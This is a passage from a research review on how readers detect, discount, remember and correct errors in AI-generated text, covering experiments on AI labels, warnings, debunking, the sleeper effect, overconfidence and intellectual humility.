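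In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o continue the openings of Czech texts in many genres. They then showed 254 native speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by the original author and one by the model. People who got no feedback picked out the human passage 55.4% of the time. Those who learned after each pair whether they had been right did so 65.1% of the time, and they improved as they went along. Choosing between two passages is easier than judging one alone, so by the standard conversion from signal detection theory, these scores correspond to about 54% and 61% accuracy on single texts, if half of them are machine-written.

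Without feedback, people did worst when they felt most certain, and were right less than half the time when they rated their confidence seven out of seven. They seem to have had the wrong idea of what machine text is like, as they tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Their odds of being right were nearly eight times higher when the human passage was the easier one than when the machine's was. Feedback cut this ratio to about 3.4, and people who received it no longer did worse when they were confident. People may therefore fail to suspect smooth machine prose partly because they expect machines to write stiffly.

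Readers seldom get such feedback outside an experiment, and what they learn about one model's style may not apply to the next.

### Whether readers notice a label

A label would spare readers this guesswork if they noticed it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short nutrition text that ChatGPT had written and a nutritional scientist had checked. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Participants rated the text and wrote a message about it to a friend. The researchers then asked whether the text had named its author. Only 41.5% of those shown the note said yes, and only 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI. The others may have overlooked the note or forgotten it within minutes, and the experiment can't show which.

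The note made little difference to trust. People rated the text's trustworthiness at 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference that was not quite significant. Even people who were aware of the note didn't trust the text significantly less, although they were less willing to share it than those who had missed the note. The texts were accurate, so trusting them was no mistake. But people with more education and better knowledge of nutrition, who needed the label least, were more likely to identify AI as the source.

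Another experiment found a much larger effect. Matveev and Matveeva (2026), in *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, gave 183 people, mostly students, the same short text about superconductors. Average trust was 5.6 out of 7 with no label, 4.1 with the label "AI-generated" after the text, and 5.4 with the label "AI-generated, human-edited". Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent with one another, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the result is right, mentioning human editing can restore most of the trust that an AI label removes.

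*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a wider body of research, which is closer to this second result. People tend to respond well to AI-written messages when they aren't told the source, but to prefer human-written ones when they know it.

Even when a label lowers trust, it may not help readers find errors. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false.

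### A warning, a disclaimer and a correction

In their own experiments, Spearing and colleagues tested whether doubts about AI stop people from relying on AI-written articles. In the first, they divided 603 American adults into six groups. A control group read a harmless article about a retiring radio host. The other five groups read a one-sided, 529-word essay in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. GPT-3.5 had written the essay and the researchers had edited it. One of these five groups saw a human byline, "Alex Kennedy". The other four saw ChatGPT's name, which the instructions repeated twice in bold.

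Three of the ChatGPT groups read an additional text. One read a passage about the strengths of AI systems before the essay. Another read a 174-word warning before the essay that AI systems reproduce human biases and can produce false information. The third saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer after the essay: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All participants then did a word puzzle for one minute. They rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics, which measured their reliance on misinformation, and their trust in AI-generated information in general.

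The second experiment, with 620 people, used a shorter article containing seven misleading arguments that ChatGPT had produced on request, with invented experts and statistics. A longer warning described this tactic of inventing evidence and attributing it to an expert. The researchers replaced the disclaimer and the passage about AI's strengths with a debunking, a 77-word note after the article. The note said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. One group got both the warning and the debunking.

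The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more each group agreed with the article's position than the control group did. The figures are approximations calculated from the reported test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

| What people read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Article by "Alex Kennedy" | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Article by ChatGPT | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| The same, with disclaimer | 0.58 | – |
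| The same, with warning | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The same, with debunking | – | 0.48 |
| The same, with warning and debunking | – | 0.20 |

The byline made no significant difference to the article's influence in either experiment. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information both times, but it didn't significantly reduce their reliance on the article. The disclaimer and the passage about AI's strengths had no significant effect on either measure. Debunking reduced reliance but didn't eliminate it. Only the people who got both the warning and the debunking did not differ significantly from the control group.

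Warnings may still help despite these results. In the second experiment the warning reduced reliance by 0.25 standard deviations (p = .071, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.02 to 0.52), and in the first by an estimated 0.07. Averaging the two gives about 0.16, with an interval from just below zero to 0.36, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the one Spearing and colleagues found for debunking. The effects of the warning and the debunking did not differ significantly, and people who got both relied on the article less than people who got only the debunking. Even the combined treatment may not have removed the article's influence completely. The estimated remaining influence was 0.20 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 0.5.

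Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers distrusted AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the arguments, and that the debunking gave them some of that knowledge. This would fit Salovich's finding that rating statements for accuracy helped people only with facts they were likely to know.

The experiments don't closely resemble ordinary use of a reference work. The articles argued for a policy, and the test statements were opinions about it, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. Someone could agree with that without believing any particular false claim in the article, whereas people mostly consult an encyclopedia for single facts. GPT-3.5, which wrote the first essay, is far behind current models. Participants answered after a minute, so the experiments can't show how long the combined treatment would keep working.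 Nobody read an accurate AI-written article on the subject, so it's unclear whether the warning would also have made people reject true information.

### Sources known to be unreliable

People may find it hard to give a source no weight at all, even when they know that it deserves none. Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, ran five small experiments, with 140 people in total, in which participants guessed whether a hidden colour was red or blue. Before each guess they saw predictions from six sources, each marked with the percentage of the time that it was right. An ideal reasoner would add up the evidence for each colour, with a source of reliability r contributing

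log[r ÷ (1 − r)].

A source that is right 65% of the time contributes 0.62. A source that is right half the time contributes log 1, or zero, because it is no more informative than a coin toss.

Participants were still biased towards the colours that the 50% sources predicted. On average, they chose as if these sources were right between 54% and 62% of the time. The exact figures depend on an assumption about how randomly people choose, but the direction of the bias doesn't. When asked, participants were partly aware that the useless sources had swayed them. People who showed more of the bias made significantly less accurate guesses in only one of the five experiments.

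Jacquot, Eskenazi and colleagues (2015), in *Source unreliability decreases but does not cancel the impact of social information*, found something similar when 25 people estimated numbers of dots. Participants felt more confident in an answer after seeing a video of another person nodding in agreement. The nod still raised their confidence, though by less, when they had learned that this person was bad at the task. Some influence was reasonable, since the researchers had put the person's success rate at between 61% and 66%, which is better than guessing, whereas the sources in Ota and colleagues' experiments were right only 50% of the time.

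Neither task involved reading, so they are only indirect evidence about encyclopedias. But they suggest that a reader who thinks a site is worthless may still believe its claims a little more after reading them.

### Learning about the source too late

In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the article still had some influence after the debunking. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people go on relying on a false claim after a credible correction. One explanation is that both the claim and the correction stay in memory, but people later recall only the claim. Another is that the claim becomes part of readers' mental model of the events described. If the claim explained why something happened, removing it leaves a gap, so readers update the model incompletely.

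Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested these explanations with a news story about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. In the story, one reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later stated that there was no evidence of this. The 435 participants learned that each reporter was either a journalist who had been accurate in the past or a blogger who had spread false information. Some learned this just before reading the reporter's statement, and others only after reading it and answering questions about what was going on. About 45 minutes later, all participants rated how far they agreed with the accusation and with conclusions that followed from it.

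Among people who knew about the reporters in advance, an accusation from a journalist had more lasting influence than one from a blogger, and a correction from a journalist reduced that influence more. Among those who found out afterwards, the reporters' credibility made no difference, even though these people learned of it long before the final test. This favours the second explanation. Readers apparently use what they know about a source while making sense of the text, and don't revise their understanding when they learn more about the source.

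Labels may therefore work better above a text than below it. König and colleagues put their note below the text, and Spearing and colleagues showed the disclaimer after readers had read the essay. Position can't fully explain the results, because a ChatGPT byline at the top of the essay didn't reduce its influence either. Hey and colleagues' descriptions may have had more effect because they gave an example of the source getting something right or wrong. A reader who sees only the name "ChatGPT" has to decide what it implies about the article.

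### Keeping the claim and losing its source

If readers do discount a claim as they read it, they still have to remember later that it deserved discounting. Working out where remembered information came from is called source monitoring, and Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the standard framework for it in 1993. On their account, people judge the source of a memory when they recall it, often from cues such as how detailed the memory is or how easily it comes to mind. They can judge wrongly. A baseball fan, for example, may remember that PolitiFact's founder once managed the White Sox and conclude that they read it on the sports pages.

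A claim can become more believable than it was at first when people remember it but forget where they came across it and credit it to a better source. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes this as one possible explanation of the illusory truth effect.

In *The Effects of Exposure to Differing Amounts of Misinformation*, Pena, Klemfuss and colleagues (2017) studied how doubts about a source affect memory. They showed 127 students a silent video of an electrician stealing from a house, then gave them a written account of it, supposedly by an earlier participant. Depending on the version, 20%, 50% or 80% of the account's sentences were misleading. The students then answered questions about the video and said whether each answer came from the video, the account, both or neither.

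Students whose account contained more misleading sentences remembered the video less accurately. They also became more sceptical of the account, which limited this effect, and those who found it less credible were better at telling which details came from the video and which from the account. Their confidence predicted their accuracy well, except on answers where the account had misled them.

This is encouraging because nobody had warned the students, who noticed from the content alone that the account was unreliable. But they had just watched the events it described, and even in the mildest version one sentence in five was misleading. That is about eleven times the share of Grokipedia's claims that contradicted Wikipedia in the LLMpedia audit. Readers of a mostly accurate article on an unfamiliar subject have much less reason to become suspicious, and so to keep track of what they learned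 from it.

The source is even easier to lose when a claim passes from one person to another. In König and colleagues' experiment, 569 people wrote a usable message to a friend about the nutrition text, and only 17 of them mentioned AI. Roughly half of the writers had seen a label. Even if all 17 mentions came from that group, about 94% of its messages left AI out. A friend who receives one of these messages sees nutrition advice from someone they know, with no mention of AI.

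### The sleeper effect

When people stop connecting a message with its untrustworthy source, they can end up more persuaded than they were just after reading it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and colleagues first found it during the Second World War, when they measured American soldiers' opinions after an army propaganda film. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

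*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combines the available experiments and traces how explanations of the effect developed. Hovland's group first thought that people forgot the untrustworthy source. But in later experiments people could still name it, so the researchers proposed that the source had stopped coming to mind along with the message. In the 1980s, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues suggested that the message and the reason to doubt it both lose their influence, but at different speeds.

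Suppose, for illustration, that an article's arguments raise a reader's agreement by 10 points, and that learning about its unreliable author lowers it by 10, so that at first the two cancel out. If the arguments lose half their influence every eight weeks and the information about the author loses half every two weeks, the net effect after t weeks is

10 × 2^(−t/8) − 10 × 2^(−t/2).

That comes to 3.4 points after two weeks, 4.6 after four and 4.4 after eight. For a while, readers agree more with the article even though they have learned nothing new.

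The effect appears only under certain conditions, and in the 1970s some reviewers thought it so unreliable that they advised researchers to give up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín found that people became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason to doubt them had a strong initial impact. The increase was larger when people learned about the source after the message, and when they were more able or more motivated to think about its content.

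The finding about motivation suggests that a critical reader who works carefully through an article's arguments, then dismisses them because a machine wrote them, may remember the arguments long after forgetting that a machine wrote them. A reader who found a flaw in the arguments should be safer, because that objection doesn't depend on remembering the author.

The sleeper effect can't explain why the ChatGPT byline failed in Spearing and colleagues' experiments, because it requires people to discount the message at first. It is more likely to weaken the treatments that worked, such as the warning combined with debunking. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which applies the idea to warnings on false news stories, reports that they help only briefly. Repeating a warning may make it last longer. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*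 (2025) tested advance warnings about a misleading climate petition over periods of up to 30 days, and reports that boosters aimed at memory prolong people's resistance. But most of this research concerns opinions or news, and people may forget a wrong date in an encyclopedia as fast as they forget its source.

### What proper discounting would take

Readers can hardly do better than chance at guessing whether a machine wrote an unlabeled text. They would therefore have to be cautious about any unlabeled text, including text that people wrote.

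When readers know that a machine wrote an article, they still have to decide how much to trust it. Suppose you are 80% sure that a journalist won an award in 1996, but an article gives the year as 1998. Suppose also that one of the two must be right. If the article is right about details like this 98% of the time, the odds in favour of 1998 are (20 ÷ 80) × (98 ÷ 2), or about 12 to 1, and you should change your mind. If it is right about them only 80% of the time, the odds are (20 ÷ 80) × (80 ÷ 20), or 1 to 1, and you should be undecided.

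The label "AI-generated" would be true of both articles. To discount a claim by the right amount, readers need to know how often the source is wrong about that kind of claim, and Hey and colleagues' results suggest that they need to know this before they start reading. A general loss of trust, like the one Matveev and Matveeva found, is likely to make readers doubt well-known facts too much and may make them doubt obscure ones too little.

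Readers also need the same information whenever they later recall the claim. Remembering that a claim came from Grokipedia helps only if they also remember how reliable Grokipedia is on such matters. Writing the source beside a note makes this easier. Checking a doubtful claim straight away is safer still, while the reason for doubting it is fresh.

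## Whether people who call themselves critical readers resist errors better

Many people who expect to be safe using machine-written reference works think of themselves as critical readers. They may be no better than average at telling true claims from false ones, and those who have the skill may not use it when it matters. In the experiments where readers repeated fewer errors, researchers had told them to rate accuracy or correct mistakes. Those results show that a checking task helps, but not that people who consider themselves critical do better without one.

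### How people rate themselves

In 2021 Nikita Salovich and David Rapp asked people to judge whether statements from a story were true, and then to rate their own performance against other people's. Participants overestimated their ability to detect the inaccurate statements, and the lowest performers overestimated it most, according to Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*. The study also tested a remedy by having people recall times when they had mistakenly relied on false ideas. False statements then influenced them less than they influenced people who hadn't done this.

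A much larger study found a similar gap for news. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) asked 8,285 Americans to judge the accuracy of headlines shown as they would appear on Facebook, and to rate their own ability to recognise made-up news compared with other Americans. About 90% put themselves above average, and the average self-rating was the 69th percentile. Three in four rated themselves higher than their performance justified.

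Self-ratings and performance correlated at only 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other. If both are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.10 means that someone whose self-rating is in the top half has about a 53% chance of performing in the top half. Dobbs and colleagues give 0.30 as a typical correlation between perceived and actual ability in other areas, which would raise that chance to about 60%.

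Respondents in the bottom quarter for performance put themselves at about the 63rd percentile, and those in the top quarter at the 74th. Most of this pattern would appear even without the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something are also bad at recognising it. If self-ratings were unrelated to performance, respondents in every quarter would put themselves at about the 69th percentile. Those in the bottom quarter, whose true average is the 13th, would then rate themselves 56 points too high, and those in the top quarter, at the 88th, 19 points too low. In the surveys, respondents in the bottom quarter rated themselves about 50 points too high. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge this objection to the Dunning–Kruger explanation, and cite work suggesting that statistical artefacts, a general tendency to rate oneself highly and real differences in self-insight all contribute.

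In the first survey, overconfident people were also more likely to visit false news sites. Of the respondents whose browsing Lyons and colleagues could follow, 6.5% visited one, and the predicted share was about six percentage points higher for people at the 95th percentile of overconfidence than for those at the 5th. A smaller sample from the second survey showed no such relation. Overconfident people were also worse at telling true from false claims about a Supreme Court nomination, and more willing to like or share false stories. These results partly reflect how overconfidence was measured. It was a person's self-rating minus their performance, so people who performed badly automatically scored higher on it. Overconfidence still helped to explain these behaviours after the researchers removed the effect of actual ability, but the surveys can't show that it caused them.

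People also tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. This may partly explain the high self-ratings. Dobbs and colleagues cite several studies in which people assumed they were less likely than others to believe misinformation. The blind spot is a particular problem when an article is slanted, because a claim that fits a reader's politics seems reasonable. Readers therefore learn little from checking their own thinking for bias and finding none. Abendroth and Richter's participants accepted about half of the false claims that suited their beliefs.

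### Confidence in single claims

It is hard for people to compare themselves with the rest of the population, because they have to know how well others do. A reader may be right that they catch most false headlines but not realise that most other people do too. Dobbs and colleagues also point out that earlier studies measured self-rated ability with only one or two questions, which makes the measure unreliable and can weaken a correlation.

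They instead asked 500 American adults about one claim at a time. The adults read 140 headlines, half of them false, and said whether each was true and how confident they were, on a four-point scale. They correctly judged 79% of the true headlines and 81% of the false ones. Their average d′ was 1.82, about the same as that of Rapp's students when they looked for errors in a story.

To see whether people were more confident when they were right, Dobbs and colleagues calculated a second score, called meta-d′. It is the d′ that a judge with perfect self-insight would need in order to produce the same relation between confidence and accuracy. Dividing one score by the other gives a measure of self-insight that allows for a person's skill at the task:

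m-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′.

The average ratio was 0.86, where 1 is ideal. Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones, but the two groups differed little in self-insight. On a set of headlines balanced between the parties, Republicans had slightly more self-insight. The least accurate participants did not have the poorest self-insight, which conflicts with the usual account of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

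Readers therefore seem to have some sense of which of their judgements are unreliable, which is good evidence for critical reading. But the m-ratio measures this insight relative to their skill at the task. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people judging a language model's answers had a d′ of about 0.3. Someone with that d′ and an m-ratio of 0.86 would have a meta-d′ of only 0.26, so their confidence would hardly distinguish their right judgements from their wrong ones. On an unfamiliar subject, a reader may make good use of what little they know and still have no useful sense of where the errors are.

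Other results on political claims are similar. Michael Geers and colleagues surveyed 1,191 Americans repeatedly over six months and found that people on both the left and the right generally knew how well they could tell accurate political information from false. They also found a difference between the two sides, which PsyPost reported under the headline *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency, study finds*. The evidence on contested science is less consistent. Geers told PsyPost that people are often unaware of how accurate their knowledge of climate change and COVID-19 is, but Dobbs and colleagues cite an experiment on COVID-19 claims that found an average m-ratio of 0.86, the same as in their own study.

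Confidence can also be almost unrelated to accuracy. For *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024) gave 258 students in Lyon 48 short news items each, on ecology, democracy and social justice. The students said how likely each item was to be true or false, and earned money for correct judgements. They were right 51.6% of the time, correctly judging 64% of the true items but only 39% of the false ones. That makes d′, a measure of how well they could tell true items from false ones, about 0.08, where 0 is chance. Confidence explained 0.12% of the variation in whether they were right.

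The researchers had chosen ambiguous items that people would judge no better than chance, so the experiment can't show how often confidence misleads people in everyday reading. When they lacked knowledge, students tended to believe items that other people had rated as precise and uncontroversial, and to doubt vague or divisive ones. These qualities were not reliable guides, because the true and false items didn't differ significantly in either. A reader with the same habit would tend to trust a Grokipedia sentence that gives an exact year and place and names an award, even when the article describes the wrong man.

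Confidence still affected what the students wanted to check. After judging each news item, they could ask to receive a fact-checking article about it later. They did so 42% of the time, and less often when they felt sure. For news they judged false, the odds of asking were about six times higher at the lowest level of confidence than at the highest, and for news they judged true, about two and a half times higher. Guigon and colleagues also found that the surer students were, the more they would pay to avoid receiving the article. Someone who checks only the claims that seem doubtful is using the same rule. It works if the claims they doubt tend to be the false ones, as was often the case with Dobbs's headlines, but not if their doubts are unrelated to the errors.

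Errors in an encyclopedia are probably more like Guigon's items than Dobbs's headlines, because the false news that fact-checkers pick tends to be striking.

### Telling readers how well they resist errors

If people's opinion of their own resistance to errors affects how carefully they read, changing that opinion should change how many errors they pick up. Salovich tested this in the fourth experiment of the dissertation. In it, 232 undergraduates read 40 statements, half of them false, rated how interesting each was, and answered questions on the same facts. Salovich then told a random third of them that the false statements had influenced them more than the average person, told another third that the statements had influenced them less, and gave the rest no feedback, regardless of their answers. All the students then repeated the procedure with 40 new statements.

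The table shows their answers about facts on which they had read a false statement, before and after the feedback.

| Answers on the test | No feedback | Told "more influenced" | Told "less influenced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts, repeated the error | 34% → 27% | 29% → 17% | 31% → 16% |
| Easy facts, answered correctly | 50% → 62% | 43% → 73% | 53% → 71% |
| Hard facts, repeated the error | 40% → 39% | 36% → 26% | 39% → 34% |
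| Hard facts, answered correctly | 18% → 17% | 14% → 20% | 17% → 18% |

Both positive and negative feedback reduced the repetition of errors significantly more than no feedback did, so praise did not make people less careful. When Salovich analysed easy and hard facts separately, positive feedback had a significant effect only on the easy ones, while negative feedback helped with both. That difference is uncertain, because a direct test of whether the effect of feedback depended on difficulty was not significant.

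The gains from feedback are smaller than they first appear in the table. Students who received no feedback also did better on easy facts the second time, possibly because the first test had shown them what to expect. Compared with no feedback, negative feedback prevented five more repeated errors per hundred easy facts and nine more per hundred hard ones. For positive feedback, the figures were eight and four, respectively.

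Feedback may also have made people more suspicious of true statements. Salovich analysed its effect only on false statements, but the dissertation gives the averages for both. After reading a true statement about a hard fact, students who had received negative feedback gave the correct answer 44% of the time, down from 48% before the feedback. In the group without feedback, the figure rose from 50% to 52%. These differences are small and may be due to chance. If they were real, someone who had received negative feedback and then read an encyclopedia article with 100 unfamiliar claims, two of them false, would repeat about 0.2 fewer errors but learn about six fewer correct facts.

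A fifth experiment left out the feedback. All 157 students knew they would read some false statements and then take a general knowledge test. Half of them also read an extra sentence saying that the task would measure how much the false information influenced their answers. After reading false statements about easy facts, these students repeated 10% of the errors and answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 18% and 64% in the other group. For hard facts, the two groups repeated errors about equally often (22% and 24%). The extra sentence didn't seem to make students reject true information, since they gave slightly more correct answers than the other group after reading true statements.

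In these experiments, what students thought of their own resistance to errors seems to have mattered less than whether they were paying attention to accuracy. This simpler explanation fits the results better than Salovich's interpretation, which gives people's beliefs about their own resistance a crucial role. Opposite messages about students' resistance had similar effects, and in the fifth experiment a sentence with no information about their resistance worked about as well on easy facts. All three messages reminded students that false statements could affect their answers and that someone was keeping track.

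Instructions on how to think may help too. *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which a brief message promoting actively open-minded thinking made people less likely to believe false information. As in Salovich's study, people had just read the message. Someone who decided years ago to be a critical reader gets no such reminder before opening an encyclopedia article, and nobody measures how much the article's errors influence them.

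### People who say they considered accuracy

In a survey that Salovich cites, more than 80% of respondents said accuracy was very or extremely important when they decided what to share on social media. The dissertation's seventh experiment examined how many people think about accuracy without being told to. Its 420 participants read 72 invented social media posts, some of which contained an error, such as one by a traveller in Marseille looking forward to exploring the capital of France. One group rated how accurate each post was, another how interesting it was, and a third how likely they would be to "like" it. All of them then took a general knowledge test and, finally, explained in their own words how they had made their ratings.

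In their explanations, 89% of the people who rated accuracy mentioned it, as did 40% of those who rated whether they would like the posts and 33% of those who rated interest. The table covers only the last two groups, whose task didn't require them to think about accuracy, and shows their answers after reading a false post.

| Answers on the test | Mentioned accuracy | Didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
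| Easy facts, repeated the error: interest group | 7% | 12% |
| Easy facts, repeated the error: "like" group | 5% | 13% |
| Easy facts, answered correctly: interest group | 85% | 70% |
| Easy facts, answered correctly: "like" group | 87% | 67% |
| Hard facts, repeated the error: interest group | 16% | 13% |
| Hard facts, repeated the error: "like" group | 13% | 12% |
| Hard facts, answered correctly: interest group | 38% | 27% |
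| Hard facts, answered correctly: "like" group | 38% | 20% |

This is the best evidence in the dissertation that people who say they pay attention to accuracy without being asked to resist errors better, but it applies only to easy facts. For hard facts, those who mentioned accuracy repeated errors at least as often as the others.

Even for easy facts, attention probably explains only part of the difference. Salovich assigned the rating tasks at random, so comparing the groups shows the effect of thinking about accuracy by itself. People who rated accuracy repeated 6% of the errors about easy facts, compared with 11% in the interest group and 9% in the "like" group, which is similar to the gap in the table. But they answered correctly only about three percentage points more often, and that difference wasn't significant. For people who mentioned accuracy unprompted, the difference was 15 to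 20 points. They also did much better on hard facts, where rating accuracy produced no improvement.

The most likely explanation is that people who mentioned accuracy knew more to begin with or tried harder. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France will notice the mistake about Marseille and may then remember considering accuracy, while someone who misses every error has less reason to mention it. People also wrote their explanations after the test, when the questions had made it obvious that the facts in the posts mattered. These explanations may therefore reflect what people knew and noticed, as well as how they set out to read.

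### Measured skill

Measures of skill predict resistance better than self-ratings do, though not very strongly. The studies of news that the Max Planck Society summarised found a link between discernment and analytical thinking, but not between discernment and education. In the experiment by Dobbs and colleagues, education did correlate with discernment, at about 0.25. That is more than twice the correlation that Lyons's group found between people's performance and their self-ratings, although the comparison is rough because the samples and tests differed.

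Good readers also make better use of corrections. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 74 students as they read pairs of short news reports. The first report gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a fire. In some pairs, the second report replaced that cause with another, such as lightning, with or without a reminder of the original claim. A questionnaire then measured how much the students still relied on the discredited cause.

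Students with higher reading proficiency relied less on the discredited cause after a correction. The only two earlier studies of the question had found the same with simpler measures, mostly of vocabulary. Wong and colleagues also report that proficiency and verbal working memory, the capacity to hold and use words in mind for a short time, helped students process information about causes as they read. Slower reading was associated with less reliance on the discredited cause, but only when the correction came without a reminder. The researchers call this finding tentative.

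A skilled reader probably builds a more coherent picture of the events in a text, and so finds it easier to replace one part of that picture. This helps when someone reads a correction to an article. The experiment doesn't show that it helps them notice an error, because the students didn't have to find the error themselves. A skilled reader who reads an uncorrected false claim in Grokipedia may understand and remember it better.

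### Humility about one's own knowledge

The clearest sign that a self-description can predict resistance to machine-written errors comes from a study of people's willingness to admit that they may be wrong. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 Polish university students how far they agreed with nine statements about their knowledge of health, such as that their views might turn out to be incorrect. Each student then read one of three conversations in which an AI assistant gave advice on exercise and mental health. GPT-4 had written all three, at the same length and in the same format.

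One conversation was scientifically accurate. A moderately pseudoscientific one included the claims that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and could completely replace psychotherapy for depression. The strongly pseudoscientific one described contracting muscles producing electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways. Students rated the information's credibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Conversation | Average credibility | Correlation with humility | 95% confidence interval |
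|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 | −0.38 to 0.31 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.06 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −0.46 | −0.69 to −0.14 |

More humble students found both pseudoscientific conversations less credible, but were no more doubtful about the accurate one. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility makes people selectively sceptical rather than more sceptical in general. If so, humility would improve discernment, which a general warning often fails to do. Humility didn't predict whether students recognised that AI was involved, so the more humble students seem to have been responding to the content.

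The evidence that the filter is selective is weaker than it looks, because there were only 33 students in each group. A significant correlation in one group and a negligible one in another don't prove that the two correlations differ. The standard test of whether they do is

z = [artanh(r₁) − artanh(r₂)] ÷ √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and artanh is a function that makes correlations easier to compare. For the accurate and strongly pseudoscientific conversations, z is about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Combining the two pseudoscientific groups raises it only to about 1.9. The confidence interval for the accurate conversation also runs as low as −0.38, so humble students may have been somewhat more sceptical of accurate advice too.

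The humility scores are hard to interpret. The average was about 4.1 out of 5, and on the items about openness to new information, more than 70% of students chose the highest answer. Claiming to be open to evidence is easy and flattering, much like claiming to read critically. Students who scored high may also have known more about health or had more scientific training, and either could explain why they doubted claims about muscles and electromagnetic fields.

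Intellectual humility is also different from thinking of oneself as a critical reader. A person may say both that their views on health could be wrong and that they seldom fall for false claims. Maynard argues that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, partly because someone who is sure they would notice an error has less reason to look for one. The humility results are compatible with this prediction but don't test it, because Rządeczka and colleagues didn't ask students how good they thought they were at spotting errors.

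The conversations also differed from a typical encyclopedia article. The pseudoscientific ones presented a whole doctrine, so a student could reject everything after recognising one absurd idea. A reader of a mostly accurate article has to find a few wrong details among hundreds of correct ones, and a low credibility rating for the whole article wouldn't identify them. Students rated the conversation immediately after reading it, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would repeat its claims later.

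Rządeczka and colleagues come closest to testing self-described critical readers on machine-written nonfiction, but they didn't select people who described themselves that way. Neither did Salovich, Lyons's group or Dobbs's group, and none of them used machine-written reference articles. In Salovich's fifth experiment, one sentence about measuring the influence of false information changed how students did on easy facts. A question about critical reading just before an article might have the same effect, so researchers testing self-described critical readers would do better to ask it days earlier, in an unrelated survey.

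## Experiments on finding errors in machine-written text

Several research groups have given people machine-written text containing errors and measured how many of the errors they caught. The texts were short passages, chatbot answers and worked solutions, and none was a full-length encyclopedia article. Detection rates ranged from about 15% to 92%. Most of that variation seems to come from differences in what the readers knew and what they had to do.

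### Contradictions in short passages

In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) put inconsistencies into AI-generated explanatory texts to see whether readers would notice them, a method borrowed from research on how readers monitor their own comprehension. An inconsistency is internal if two parts of a text conflict, and external if the text conflicts with what people know about the world.

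In the first experiment, readers believed that a human or an AI had written the passages, or saw no author. The supposed author made no significant difference to their hit rate, discernment (d′) or response bias, so believing that an AI had written the text didn't make them noticeably more suspicious. Spearing and colleagues likewise found that a ChatGPT byline didn't reduce readers' reliance on an essay.

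In an exploratory analysis by Flores Cruz, reading comprehension and working memory did predict who found errors. Wong and colleagues had linked similar abilities to making good use of corrections. Flores Cruz's result suggests that these abilities also help readers find errors, but it needs repeating.

The second experiment showed text at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute. People caught more errors at the slowest speed than at the fastest, but they were also more willing to flag things in general, and their discernment didn't differ. Slowing the text down therefore had the same kind of effect as the imaginary warning given to Reader B. Someone who read an article slowly instead of skimming it would probably flag more errors but also doubt more true claims.

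### Learning from a source that is sometimes wrong

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether people learning a subject notice a chatbot's mistakes. They recruited 177 college students and adult learners to study introductory statistics on a website like those of online course providers. A chatbot answered questions, and the researchers programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics. Participants could also use an online textbook and search the web. The researchers told them to report any problem using a button under each answer, and paid a small bonus for doing so.

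On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also made people less confident that they could learn the subject.

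The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 30 points or more. Some people may also have noticed an error without reporting it, but if most had done so, their scores probably would not have fallen by half.

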